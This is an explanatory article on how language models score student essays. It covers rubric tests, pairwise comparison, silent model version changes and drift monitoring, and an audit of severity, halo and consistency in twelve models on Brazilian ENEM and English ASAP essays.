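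An offset is also specific to one prompt. Llama's cohesion scores needed a correction of 0.12 points with the short prompt and 0.55 with the long one, so anyone who rewrites the rubric has to estimate the offset again. A new model version also requires a new estimate. Sunkavalli's audit of twelve models also covers calibration on human-scored essays.

### Changing the rubric to see whether scores follow

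If a model scores essays equally well without the rubric, it may be applying a general sense of good writing that it learned in training. This works for many essays because most rubrics reward similar things. In that case, high agreement with human raters is weak evidence that the model is following this particular rubric.

The difference matters when a rubric asks for something unusual. A history teacher might want to score only the use of sources and ignore the quality of the prose. A model that scores general quality will favor a fluent essay with thin evidence, and the teacher could not have predicted this from a good QWK on ordinary essays.

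You can test whether a model follows the rubric by having it score the same essays with two different rubrics, one for evidence alone and one for grammar alone. Some of the essays should have strong evidence and poor grammar, and others the reverse. If the model follows the rubric, the first group should score higher for evidence and the second higher for grammar. Ideally, trained raters would also score the essays with both rubrics, to establish how far the scores should move. Scores should stay the same when only the rubric's wording changes, not its meaning. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that scores are more stable if the system fixes its interpretation of the rubric in advance, ties judgments to evidence in the text and aligns its scores with the human scale.

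Researchers have run parts of this test on other kinds of text. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers in a rubric so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. On a collection of summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same judgment after the reversal 82% of the time, compared with 86% when it was given the original prompt again. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 65% and 90%. The models mostly followed the new labels, although the numbers themselves still had some effect. But a model could pass the reversal test perfectly by relying entirely on its general sense of quality and then looking up which number meant "excellent".

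Reversing the criterion is a more demanding test. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the small model Qwen2.5-7B decide whether answers to health questions met a criterion, then whether they met its opposite. The verdict changed for only 17% of a Gemma model's answers and 32% of a Llama model's. These low rates probably overstate the problem. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and an answer that never mentions scans can fail both "recommends a scan" and "advises against a scan". The judge is also far weaker than the models a school would use today.

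Other evidence suggests that models judge responses partly on general quality, even when given specific criteria. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), Qwen3 models that chose between two responses using explicit criteria were clearly less accurate when the criteria went against what most people prefer.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied the internal activity of 25 small models as they scored English exam responses. They took 26 good responses and had another model damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between the good and damaged versions to get a "direction" for each criterion, then added these directions back while the model scored a damaged response. Adding the direction that matched the damage raised the score by only 0.007 points more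 than adding a different one, or about 2% of the effect. If the models judged the criteria separately, the grammar direction should have helped a response with damaged grammar much more than the vocabulary direction did.

That looks like a halo effect inside the model. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether it is a fault or an accurate reproduction of how human raters score, since their separate scores also tend to be correlated. Their study also used base models, which haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, so ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently.

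A rubric matters when it contains facts the model needs. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade AI-written answers to 12 Taiwanese exam questions. Lin measured reliability as the share of score variation that came from differences between answers rather than between graders. Reliability was 0.88 with the full rubric, 0.89 with the criteria removed but the official answer kept, and 0.63 without the official answer. The essays, which had no official answer, all received almost the same score, with or without a rubric. Because no human scored them, we can't tell whether they were in fact equally good.

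### Choosing the better of two essays

Some researchers argue that a language model would do better comparing essays than assigning rubric levels. Human raters often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. In comparative judgment, a rater picks the better essay in many pairs, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale.

Kim and Jo tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seventh-graders' and tenth-graders' stories. The prompt contained one criterion, its description and two essays, and asked only which essay was better. They analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each essay a quality value λ:

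probability that A beats B = exp(λA − λB) ÷ (1 + exp(λA − λB))

Two essays of equal quality each win half the time. If essay A's value is 1 higher than essay B's, A wins about 73% of the time. Kim and Jo then converted the values to the rubric's score range.

With GPT-4, average QWK rose from 0.57 with rubric scoring to 0.67 with comparisons. Nearly all of that gain came from the seventh-graders' stories, where QWK rose from 0.40 to 0.61. The rubric for those stories had about 66 words per criterion. For the tenth-graders' stories, whose rubric had about 543 words per criterion, QWK was 0.73 with rubric scoring and 0.74 with comparisons. So comparisons may mainly make up for a short rubric, though the two sets also differed in their writers and scales. Having GPT-4 expand the short rubric, and adding example essays, didn't significantly improve its rubric scoring.

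The conversion to scores also gave comparisons a large advantage because it stretched the results across the whole scale, which automatically removes most compression and severity. This suited the test because Kim and Jo had picked about 30 essays per criterion to represent the score levels roughly evenly. In an ordinary class, where most essays deserve a middling score, the same method would give too many essays top and bottom scores. A version with finer scores reached 0.78, above the 0.73 between human raters, but the 0.78 came from comparing the model with the raters' average, which is easier to match than a single rater.

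Later work gives indirect reasons for caution about pairwise comparison. Earlier research had found that models comparing two answers tend to favor longer ones and those from their own model family. Lin found neither preference when models graded with a rubric. Claude's answers were more than twice as long as GPT's but got almost the same average score. However, Lin didn't run a pairwise version. The Qwen3 models that drifted toward popular preferences were also choosing between two responses, so pairwise comparison doesn't ensure that a model follows the criteria.

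Comparing every pair of essays also takes many requests, 435 for 30 essays and 11,175 for 150. Kim and Jo suggest comparing new essays with a few that humans have already graded. With two graded essays at each of six levels, 150 new essays would need 1,800 comparisons. The scores would then depend on fixed examples of each level as well as on the model's own standard. This might make them steadier when the model changes, but the study didn't test it.

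## How the model behind an unchanged prompt gets replaced

The offset that Kucia and colleagues proposed and the decision tables that García-Varela's team refined each work for only one model version. Both need retesting when the version changes, but users don't always know that it has. Even if the user's prompt stays the same, a provider can switch the default model in its chat app, point an alias at a newer model, retire a snapshot, or change the hidden instructions and software around a model.

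### ChatGPT's default model

Anyone who pastes a rubric into ChatGPT gets a score from whichever model OpenAI currently offers on their plan. OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6 on October 7, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts got GPT-6 Sol. A day later, Free and Go accounts began getting GPT-6 Luna, which costs developers a twentieth as much. Two teachers on different plans could therefore paste in the same rubric and essay and get scores from different models.

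Saved work moves to new models too. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, existing conversations and projects switched to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two versions that Kay and colleagues tested, left ChatGPT on March 11, about four months after its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reports a notice period of 90 days for removing o3 from the app but only 30 for GPT-4.5.

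A custom GPT is a saved ChatGPT assistant with its own instructions and reference files, so it's an obvious place to keep a rubric and scored examples. Its creator can recommend a model but can't lock the GPT to it. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, ChatGPT may select a similar model if the recommended one isn't available. Users can also pick another model. When OpenAI retires a model, custom GPTs that use it move to the closest newer one. A creator can restore old instructions from the version history, but not a retired model.

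OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs and help creators move their workflows to plugins. The retirement date for most affected Enterprise workspaces is December 11, 2026. A department that keeps its rubric in a custom GPT will have to move the prompt as well as check the model.

### Retired snapshots and rerouted names

Developers who use an API can choose a snapshot, which gives them much more control, but only until the provider retires it. The three large providers handle this differently:

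| Provider | Stated notice | What happens to later requests | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | They fail | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Google | An earliest shutdown date for stable models | Some go to a newer model | Gemini 3.7 Flash: rerouted 8 weeks after release |

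OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half of OpenAI's own minimum for generally available models. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no such reason. After that date, most researchers won't be able to repeat the GPT-4o studies of Johnson and Zhang or Burleigh and colleagues. Fine-tuning a model on scored essays doesn't avoid the problem, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models.

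Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists among the downsides of retiring models that researchers can no longer use them in comparative studies. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday, but this doesn't help people who need a retired model to score essays now.

Google's practice is the riskiest for a grader because it reroutes requests for deprecated models to newer ones. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on August 13, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose requests now go to 3.6 Flash. If these requests failed instead, someone would have to choose and test a replacement. With rerouting, a user who specified one version gets normal-looking scores from another.

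A user who chooses an alias has at least accepted that the model will change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the alias chat-latest on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview model in January and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. If a teacher began the school year grading with chat-latest, the model would have changed at least twice by December.

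OpenAI and Anthropic email API customers before retiring a model those customers use. If a school uses another company's marking app, the email goes to that company. Anthropic tells customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check retirement dates themselves instead of relying on an email.

### Updates that keep the model's name

Users are more likely to miss a change when the model keeps its name. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to make its responses "more measured and grounded in tone". It later updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make responses easier to read. According to 9to5Mac, it then released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation under the same name. OpenAI announced all three changes, but a teacher would have little reason to connect an announcement about writing style with essay scores. None of the announcements covers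 scoring, so we don't know whether the updates changed essay scores.

Changes to the software around a model can also affect scores. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in both and recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations. Typed essays shouldn't be affected, but a photographed handwritten essay could have scored differently before and after the fix.

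Chat apps also add a system prompt that users normally don't see. If the provider adds an instruction to be encouraging, for example, the model could score more leniently even though its weights and the teacher's prompt stay the same. This is the hardest change for a user to notice, because nothing on the screen has to change, including the model's name.

A new model can also lack settings that a study or a marking script relied on. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, Google has deprecated the setting, and Anthropic removed it from the API version of October 21, 2026. A script that sets the temperature to 0 may stop working, and without that setting the new model's scores may vary more from run to run. Anyone comparing versions then has to score each essay several times to separate a real shift from random variation.

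### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early demonstration, compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using the same prompts on eight tasks. One task was to decide whether a number was prime. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so guessing would get about 50% right. The table shows accuracy with and without an instruction to think step by step.

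| Model | Without the instruction, March → June | With the instruction, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.6% → 51.0% | 84.0% → 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5% → 60.4% | 49.6% → 76.2% |

With the instruction, GPT-4 got much worse while GPT-3.5 got much better. The March GPT-4 usually wrote out its steps, averaging 638 characters per response. The June version averaged 4 characters, because it ignored the instruction and just answered yes or no. It called almost every number composite (not prime).

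Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that it showed the model's behaviour had changed, not that the model had lost capability. A model can have an ability without using it in response to a particular prompt. Providers regularly fine-tune models after their main training, which can bring out an ability or suppress it.

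They also found a flaw in the first version of the paper. It had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always guessed "prime" would get a perfect score. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this evidence, neither version could tell primes from composites.

Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers in a revised paper, which is the source of the figures in the table. The large drop remained, but this may not contradict the reply, because the two sets of composites were very different. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many of them were even or ended in 5, and the March GPT-4 could recognise those as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes roughly 95% of the composites in that range. The March version may well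 have handled easy numbers properly and guessed on hard ones.

### Why changed behaviour is enough to move a score

For someone scoring essays, it doesn't matter much whether GPT-4 lost an ability or stopped using it. Suppose an essay falls between a 3 and a 4, and the rubric separates them with "somewhat focused" and "clearly focused". An update can change which score the model tends to choose, much as GPT-4 went from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite". The new version may be equally able to assess the essay and still give it a lower score.

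Many prompts ask for an explanation before the score, and a new version might also skip that explanation, as the June GPT-4 skipped its steps. In Duolingo's study, asking for an explanation made a large difference when the prompt contained no scored examples.

Even a change in format can cause trouble. On the coding task, the June GPT-4 added extra text around its code, so the output wouldn't run as it stood and the test counted it as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. A marking program that expects a bare number could similarly misread "between 3 and 4" or "4 out of 6".

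The distinction is more useful when deciding what to do next. If the ability is still there, a different prompt may bring it out again, and in a talk later that year Narayanan and Kapoor noted that this took slightly different prompts. Yoshida's results fit this, since the January 2024 GPT-4 agreed best with human scores when the prompt left out the examples that had helped other versions. But someone has to notice the problem first, and finding a new prompt takes time and human-scored essays.

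### Lower scores from weaker essays or a harsher grader

If a class averages 4.0 in September and 3.6 in October, the essays may have got worse or the grader may have become more severe. Re-scoring an anchor set can separate the two. Here is an invented example:

| Essays | September average | October average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New essays, scored by the model | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Anchor essays, human scores | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
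| Anchor essays, scored by the model | 3.9 | 3.6 | −0.3 |

The anchor essays are the same in both months, so the 0.3 drop in their scores must come from the grader. If the grader's scores for the new essays also shifted down by 0.3, differences in the students or the assignment can explain only the remaining 0.1 of the drop on those essays.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this idea into a method for continuous monitoring. Li's setting is a company that uses a model to score its chatbot's responses and needs to know whether a falling average means a worse chatbot or a changed judge. The main version of the method works like this:

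1. Before monitoring begins, set aside 200 responses with human scores. Have the judge score them, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
2. After every fifth new response, pick one of the 200 at random and have the current judge score it again.
3. Raise an alarm for the judge if its gap from the human scores moves away from the recorded average.
4. Separately, raise an alarm for the chatbot if scores on new responses fall.
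5. If only one alarm goes off, accept what it indicates. If both do, blame the judge, unless its alarm comes much later than the chatbot's.

The last step is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new responses. The chatbot's alarm can then go off first even though the chatbot hasn't changed, so Li waits for up to 300 more responses before concluding that it has.

### Checking as often as you like

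Repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% threshold, a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. After 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that checks after every response will probably get an alarm eventually, even if the judge hasn't changed.

An anytime-valid test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, no matter how often someone looks at the results or when they stop. Li's version works like a series of fair bets. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the judge has changed. To look for a more severe judge, it updates the total after each re-scored anchor:

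new total = old total × (1 + stake × (recorded average gap − current gap))

Li first rescales the gaps to lie between 0 and 1. The stake can depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets neither make nor lose money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A second series of bets tests whether the judge has become more lenient, which raises the overall false-alarm limit to 10%.

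Suppose a grader on a scale from 1 to 6 becomes half a point more severe. This shift is a tenth of the scale, and Li's rescaling halves it to 0.05. If every essay showed the same shift, a stake of 1 would multiply the total by 1.05 at each anchor, and the total would pass 20 at the 62nd anchor. With one anchor for every five new essays, that would take about 310 new essays. Real gaps vary from essay to essay, which slows the test. Li's method can speed it up by adjusting the stake as evidence accumulates.

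### A model swap and a stricter prompt

Li tested the method on two public collections with human ratings, one of chatbot responses and one of summaries. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, and the judge changed after the 300th. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another, the model stayed the same but got a stricter scoring prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when undecided. The stricter prompt could also stand in for a change to hidden instructions.

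| Result | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms about the judge, no change | 2 of 60 runs | 2 of 60 |
| Model swap detected, 200 anchors | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Model swap detected, 50 anchors re-scored a quarter as often | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt correctly blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms with a repeated ordinary test | 75% | 67% |

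In some runs with the stricter prompt, the chatbot's responses or the summaries also got worse. Li's rule still identifies the judge as the cause in those runs, so a real decline can go unnoticed until someone has resolved the problem with the judge.

The 60 out of 60 slightly overstates the detection rate. Elsewhere Li reports 97% for the same setup, or 58 of 60, probably because two of the alarms came before the swap. Li calls the swap a "silent version bump", but Li carried it out, and it replaced a Pro model with one from the lighter Flash line. All 60 runs use the same scores from the same two models, so they show only how reliably the method detects this swap. Other version changes could be easier or harder to detect. Repeating the experiment today would be difficult because Google now sends requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to its successor.

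The number of anchors mattered a lot. The swap was subtle, moving the average scores for chatbot responses by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test with a much larger artificial shift, the method was so slow with the small anchor set that it wrongly attributed the shift to the chatbot in 98 of 120 runs. Using too few anchors can therefore be worse than using none if people trust the result.

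Even with 200 anchors, the method typically needed 498 new chatbot responses to detect the swap. A teacher with 150 essays would have returned them all by then. Schools that know about the change can re-score the whole anchor set on the day the new model arrives, so continuous monitoring is more useful for unannounced changes. Sunkavalli's audit tries a much smaller monitor with 20 essays.

Li's test also measures only the average gap, so it would miss score compression that left the average unchanged. Individual scores can also change a lot when the average barely does. After the model swap, the average helpfulness score rose by 0.06, but the two judges gave the same score to only 64% of the responses. A school should therefore check the spread of scores and exact agreement on its anchor set as well as the average.

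### Replacing a grader that compares

Replacing the model also affects scoring by comparison, which Kim and Jo tried with stories. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested what happens when a newer or larger model replaces the judge. They used four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models. On three of the four datasets, the judge picked the better of two responses. On the fourth, it gave each response one of three ratings.

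Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a clear improvement after correction for multiple testing. Both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models, where accuracy on a test with deliberately misleading responses rose from 46% to 62%. None of the nine steps from one MiniMax release to the next made a significant difference. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was right 77% of the time and the smallest 78%.

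Two versions of a model can have similar accuracy as judges and still make different choices. If each gets 85 of 100 comparisons right, they can disagree on up to 30 of them, since their mistakes may fall on different pairs. A ranking of essays could therefore change noticeably after an upgrade that barely affects accuracy.

The order of the two responses also affected the verdicts. Swapping them changed the smallest Qwen3 model's choice 32% of the time and the newest MiniMax model's choice 15% of the time. Anyone who scores essays by comparison should therefore show each pair in both orders. Asking the same model repeatedly helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46% to 48%.

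When two judges debated a verdict in Yang, Hou and Yang's study, the software counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for response A and didn't record how often this happened. Accuracy in some debates rose by about 30 percentage points, but the team couldn't tell how much of that came from the debate. They recommend keeping the raw responses and reporting how many the program could read. The same practice would be just as useful for essay scores, where a new version's formatting could otherwise look like a change in severity.

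### HealthBench and its named grader

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI responses to health questions, is a good example of documentation. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and a model grader decides whether a response meets them. OpenAI named the grader, GPT-4.1, and compared its decisions with physicians' on a subset of the criteria. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

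Naming the grader lets readers see when a later result comes from a different one, but it doesn't keep the grader available. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the general-use replacement, but the comparison with physicians doesn't show how well Luna would grade. The physicians' decisions are still available, so anyone can test Luna against them on the same responses before comparing new HealthBench scores with old ones.

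## Twelve models audited as essay raters across five version changes

Li's experiment covered a single model swap, on chatbot responses and summaries. In August 2026, Sunkavalli tested five version changes on student essays, keeping the essays, prompt and settings the same before and after each change. The study checks each model roughly as an exam board checks new raters, for severity, halo and consistency as well as agreement with human scores.

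### The essays and the models

Of the 2,377 essays, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM awards 0 to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. In *Essay-BR*, Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021) describe collecting such essays from two websites that score students' practice work. The sites used slightly different scales, so the researchers converted the scores to ENEM's.

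In the real exam, at least two reviewers score each essay. The collection has only one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. If the website graders were generous, every model would look too severe. The differences between models wouldn't change, though, and most of the results below concern those differences.

The other 1,400 essays are in English and come from ASAP, a collection released for a 2012 competition. Two trained raters scored each essay independently, so these human scores are much more useful. Because both collections are public, Sunkavalli checked whether the models could continue essays from their first 150 words, and found no sign of verbatim memorisation.

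All twelve models ran on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies. Six were Anthropic's Claude models, three were Amazon's Nova models, two were Meta's Llama models and one was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. None came from OpenAI or Google, so the study provides no direct evidence on ChatGPT or Gemini.

Each model scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. The Portuguese prompt contained the five official criteria, and the English prompts contained guides condensed from the official scoring materials. A limit of 100 tokens (word fragments) per response left no room for an explanation before the score, and no condition included scored examples. Explaining first and seeing scored examples had both helped GPT-4 a lot in Duolingo's study, so these results apply to a rubric prompt without either. The whole project took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

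### Predictions fixed in advance

Sunkavalli registered the main predictions and analyses, meaning that they were written down before data collection so that the results couldn't influence them.

| Registered prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Models differ substantially in severity | Supported |
| Correcting for severity changes which models agree best with humans | Not supported |
| Models show more halo than trained human raters | Narrowly supported, then reversed by a later check |
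| One or two requests give a repeatable score | Supported |
| Models are as accurate as a second trained rater | Not supported |
| A version change shifts severity but leaves agreement the same | Refuted |

The tests of remedies came later and are exploratory. So are the results on weak and strong essays.

This registration offers less protection than usual. Sunkavalli worked alone, kept the dated plan in a private version history, and uploaded it to a public registry only after collecting the data. Language models did a substantial part of the data collection, analysis and drafting. But Sunkavalli published the raw responses and code, and prominently reported three failed predictions, which someone adjusting the plan to fit the results would be unlikely to do.

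### The many-facet Rasch model

If one rater's essays average 600 and another's average 500, the second rater may be harsher or may have received worse essays. The many-facet Rasch model separates these explanations by estimating everything that affects a score at once. Sunkavalli's version is:

log(P<sub>k</sub> ÷ P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ<sub>k</sub>

P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a rater gives level k on a criterion, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the level just below. The terms on the right are:

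- θ, the quality of the essay
- α, the severity of the rater
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion
- ρ, the effect of the particular repetition (first, second or third)
- τ<sub>k</sub>, the difficulty of reaching level k from the level below

The human scores have a severity of zero by definition. Llama 3.3's severity was −0.38 logits and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 2.34, a difference of 2.72. Suppose Llama, choosing between 80 and 120 points for an essay's grammar, gives 120 three times out of four, or odds of 3 to 1. Sonnet 4.6's odds for the same essay would be lower by a factor of e<sup>2.72</sup>, about 15, so it would give 120 about one time in six.

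The equation assumes that a rater is equally severe with every essay and that scores on different criteria are otherwise independent. Real raters often don't meet these assumptions. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which applied the equation to hate speech ratings from nine language models, explains that Rasch researchers treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions and don't adjust the equation to remove it.

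Sunkavalli's data fit the equation poorly because a model's five scores for one essay were too similar to each other. Sunkavalli therefore used the equation only to describe the data and checked the severity results against plain averages. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, which is unsurprising because every model scored every essay, so none could have received an easier batch.

### A severity gap that correlation misses

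The table compares each model's scores with the human scores on the Portuguese essays. The error is the root mean squared error. I calculated the remaining error in the last column from the two earlier columns given in points, using the fact that the squared error equals the squared average difference plus the squared remaining error.

| Model | Correlation | Average difference | Error | Error without the average difference |
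|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −40 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | −55 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Pro | 0.51 | −63 | 167 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | −101 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.55 | −127 | 204 | 160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | −137 | 210 | 159 |
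| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 | 153 |

Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by 219 points on average, which is more than one 40-point step on each of the five criteria. Their correlations with the human scores are nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, so anyone choosing between them by correlation would miss this difference.

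The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180 points. Seven of the twelve models had larger errors.

After the average difference is removed, Sonnet 4.6 goes from the largest error to the smallest, and Llama 3.3 has the largest. Much of this comes from how widely each model's scores vary. The published figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 95 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 180 for Llama 3.3. When scores correlate only moderately with the human ones, keeping them near the middle keeps the errors small. The registered test of model rankings used QWK, which doesn't reward scores near the middle in the same way, and it found no reliable reordering. The largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that the test required, so reversals below that threshold remain possible.

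On the English essays, all eleven remaining models gave lower scores than the trained raters on all four sets. The gap between the harshest and most lenient model was 15% to 33% of the score range, compared with about 1% between the two humans. Eleven raters will have a wider gap than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans. On the first set, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about two points too low on a scale from 1 to 6.

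Models aren't always this harsh. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper, used a Rasch analysis of English essays and found that a model was about as severe as the human expert. Six of the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested did not score below the human average.

Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, about 94% of model pairs kept the same order of severity in Portuguese but only about 78% did in English, so the English order depends partly on the particular wording used. Asking for a single score out of 1,000 on the Portuguese essays, instead of five separate scores, shifted some models' severity by as much as 0.79 human standard deviations, or around 140 points.

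### Weak essays and strong essays

On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this apparently severe score compression comes from unusually generous or harsh human scores, as in Kay's study.

The English essays allow a better test because they have two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped them by the first rater's score and compared the models with the second rater, whose errors don't affect the grouping. All 11 models still showed compression on two sets. There was none on the third set, and on the fourth, which contains long stories, the pattern was usually reversed.

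So compression does occur on some assignments, though the Portuguese figures overstate it. A teacher needs some human scores, preferably two per essay, to tell whether it affects their assignment.

### Three scores for the same essay

Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to AP Chinese responses. Here is the division for Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays:

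| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% |
| Differences in severity between models | 16.7% |
| Models disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated scores from the same model | 7.8% |
| Differences between questions | 3.5% |
| Models being harsher on particular questions | 1.0% |

Averaging repeated scores from one model reduces only the 7.8%. Sunkavalli's measure of consistency after k repetitions is:

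dependability = essay variance ÷ (essay variance + repetition variance ÷ k)

With the panel's average figures, this is 0.88 for one score and 0.96 for the average of three scores. Nine models reached the registered target of 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two.

Repeated scores from one model typically differed from that model's average by about 43 points. Averaging 100 of them would cut the typical difference to about 4 points, but Sonnet 4.6's average would still be 189 points too low. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation across repetitions, depending on the model, but changed average scores by at most 9 points.

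The registered accuracy test compared the models with a second trained rater on the English essays. Even the best model on each set usually lost:

| English set | Error of the best model | Error between the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The same mixture of stable and conflicting scores appears in short science answers. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 answers three times each. All three were highly reliable, with values of 0.977 or above on the usual statistic. But with the same pass mark, the GPT model passed 69% of the answers officially labelled correct, while Qianwen passed only 50%.

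### A halo result that reversed

Sunkavalli measured halo using residuals, the differences between a rater's actual scores and the scores the Rasch model predicts. The residuals correlate when a rater who scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to do so on argument.

In the registered comparison, the average correlation was 0.26 for the models on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained raters on two of the English sets. This just exceeded the required margin of 0.10. But the two groups had scored different essays in different languages with different criteria, so Sunkavalli later had the models score the English essays on the same traits as the humans:

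| English set | Models, median | Models, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Now the humans mostly showed more halo. Their scores were the same in both analyses, but their halo figures rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the models.

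This is probably because the combined analysis estimates each essay's quality mainly from the eleven models' scores. If a human likes an essay more than the models do, all of that person's scores for it are higher than predicted, which the analysis counts as halo. So the second comparison may be unfair to the humans, just as the first was probably unfair to the models. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that the second check might never have happened if the first result had been the opposite.

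Better evidence supports reducing halo by scoring each criterion in a separate request. When Sunkavalli tested this with six low-cost models on 125 Portuguese essays, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This takes five times as many requests, and less halo doesn't by itself make the separate scores more accurate. It is still worth trying where students will use those scores to decide what to revise.

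### Five version changes

All five version changes shifted the average score on the Portuguese essays by more than chance could plausibly explain. To set the threshold for chance, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the sign of each essay's score change many times, as if it didn't matter which version was newer, and recorded the largest average shift this produced across the five pairs. Because of rounding, the shifts in the table may be a point off from the averages beside them.

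| Version change | Shift | Average difference from humans | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | −101 → −56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −56 → −189 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
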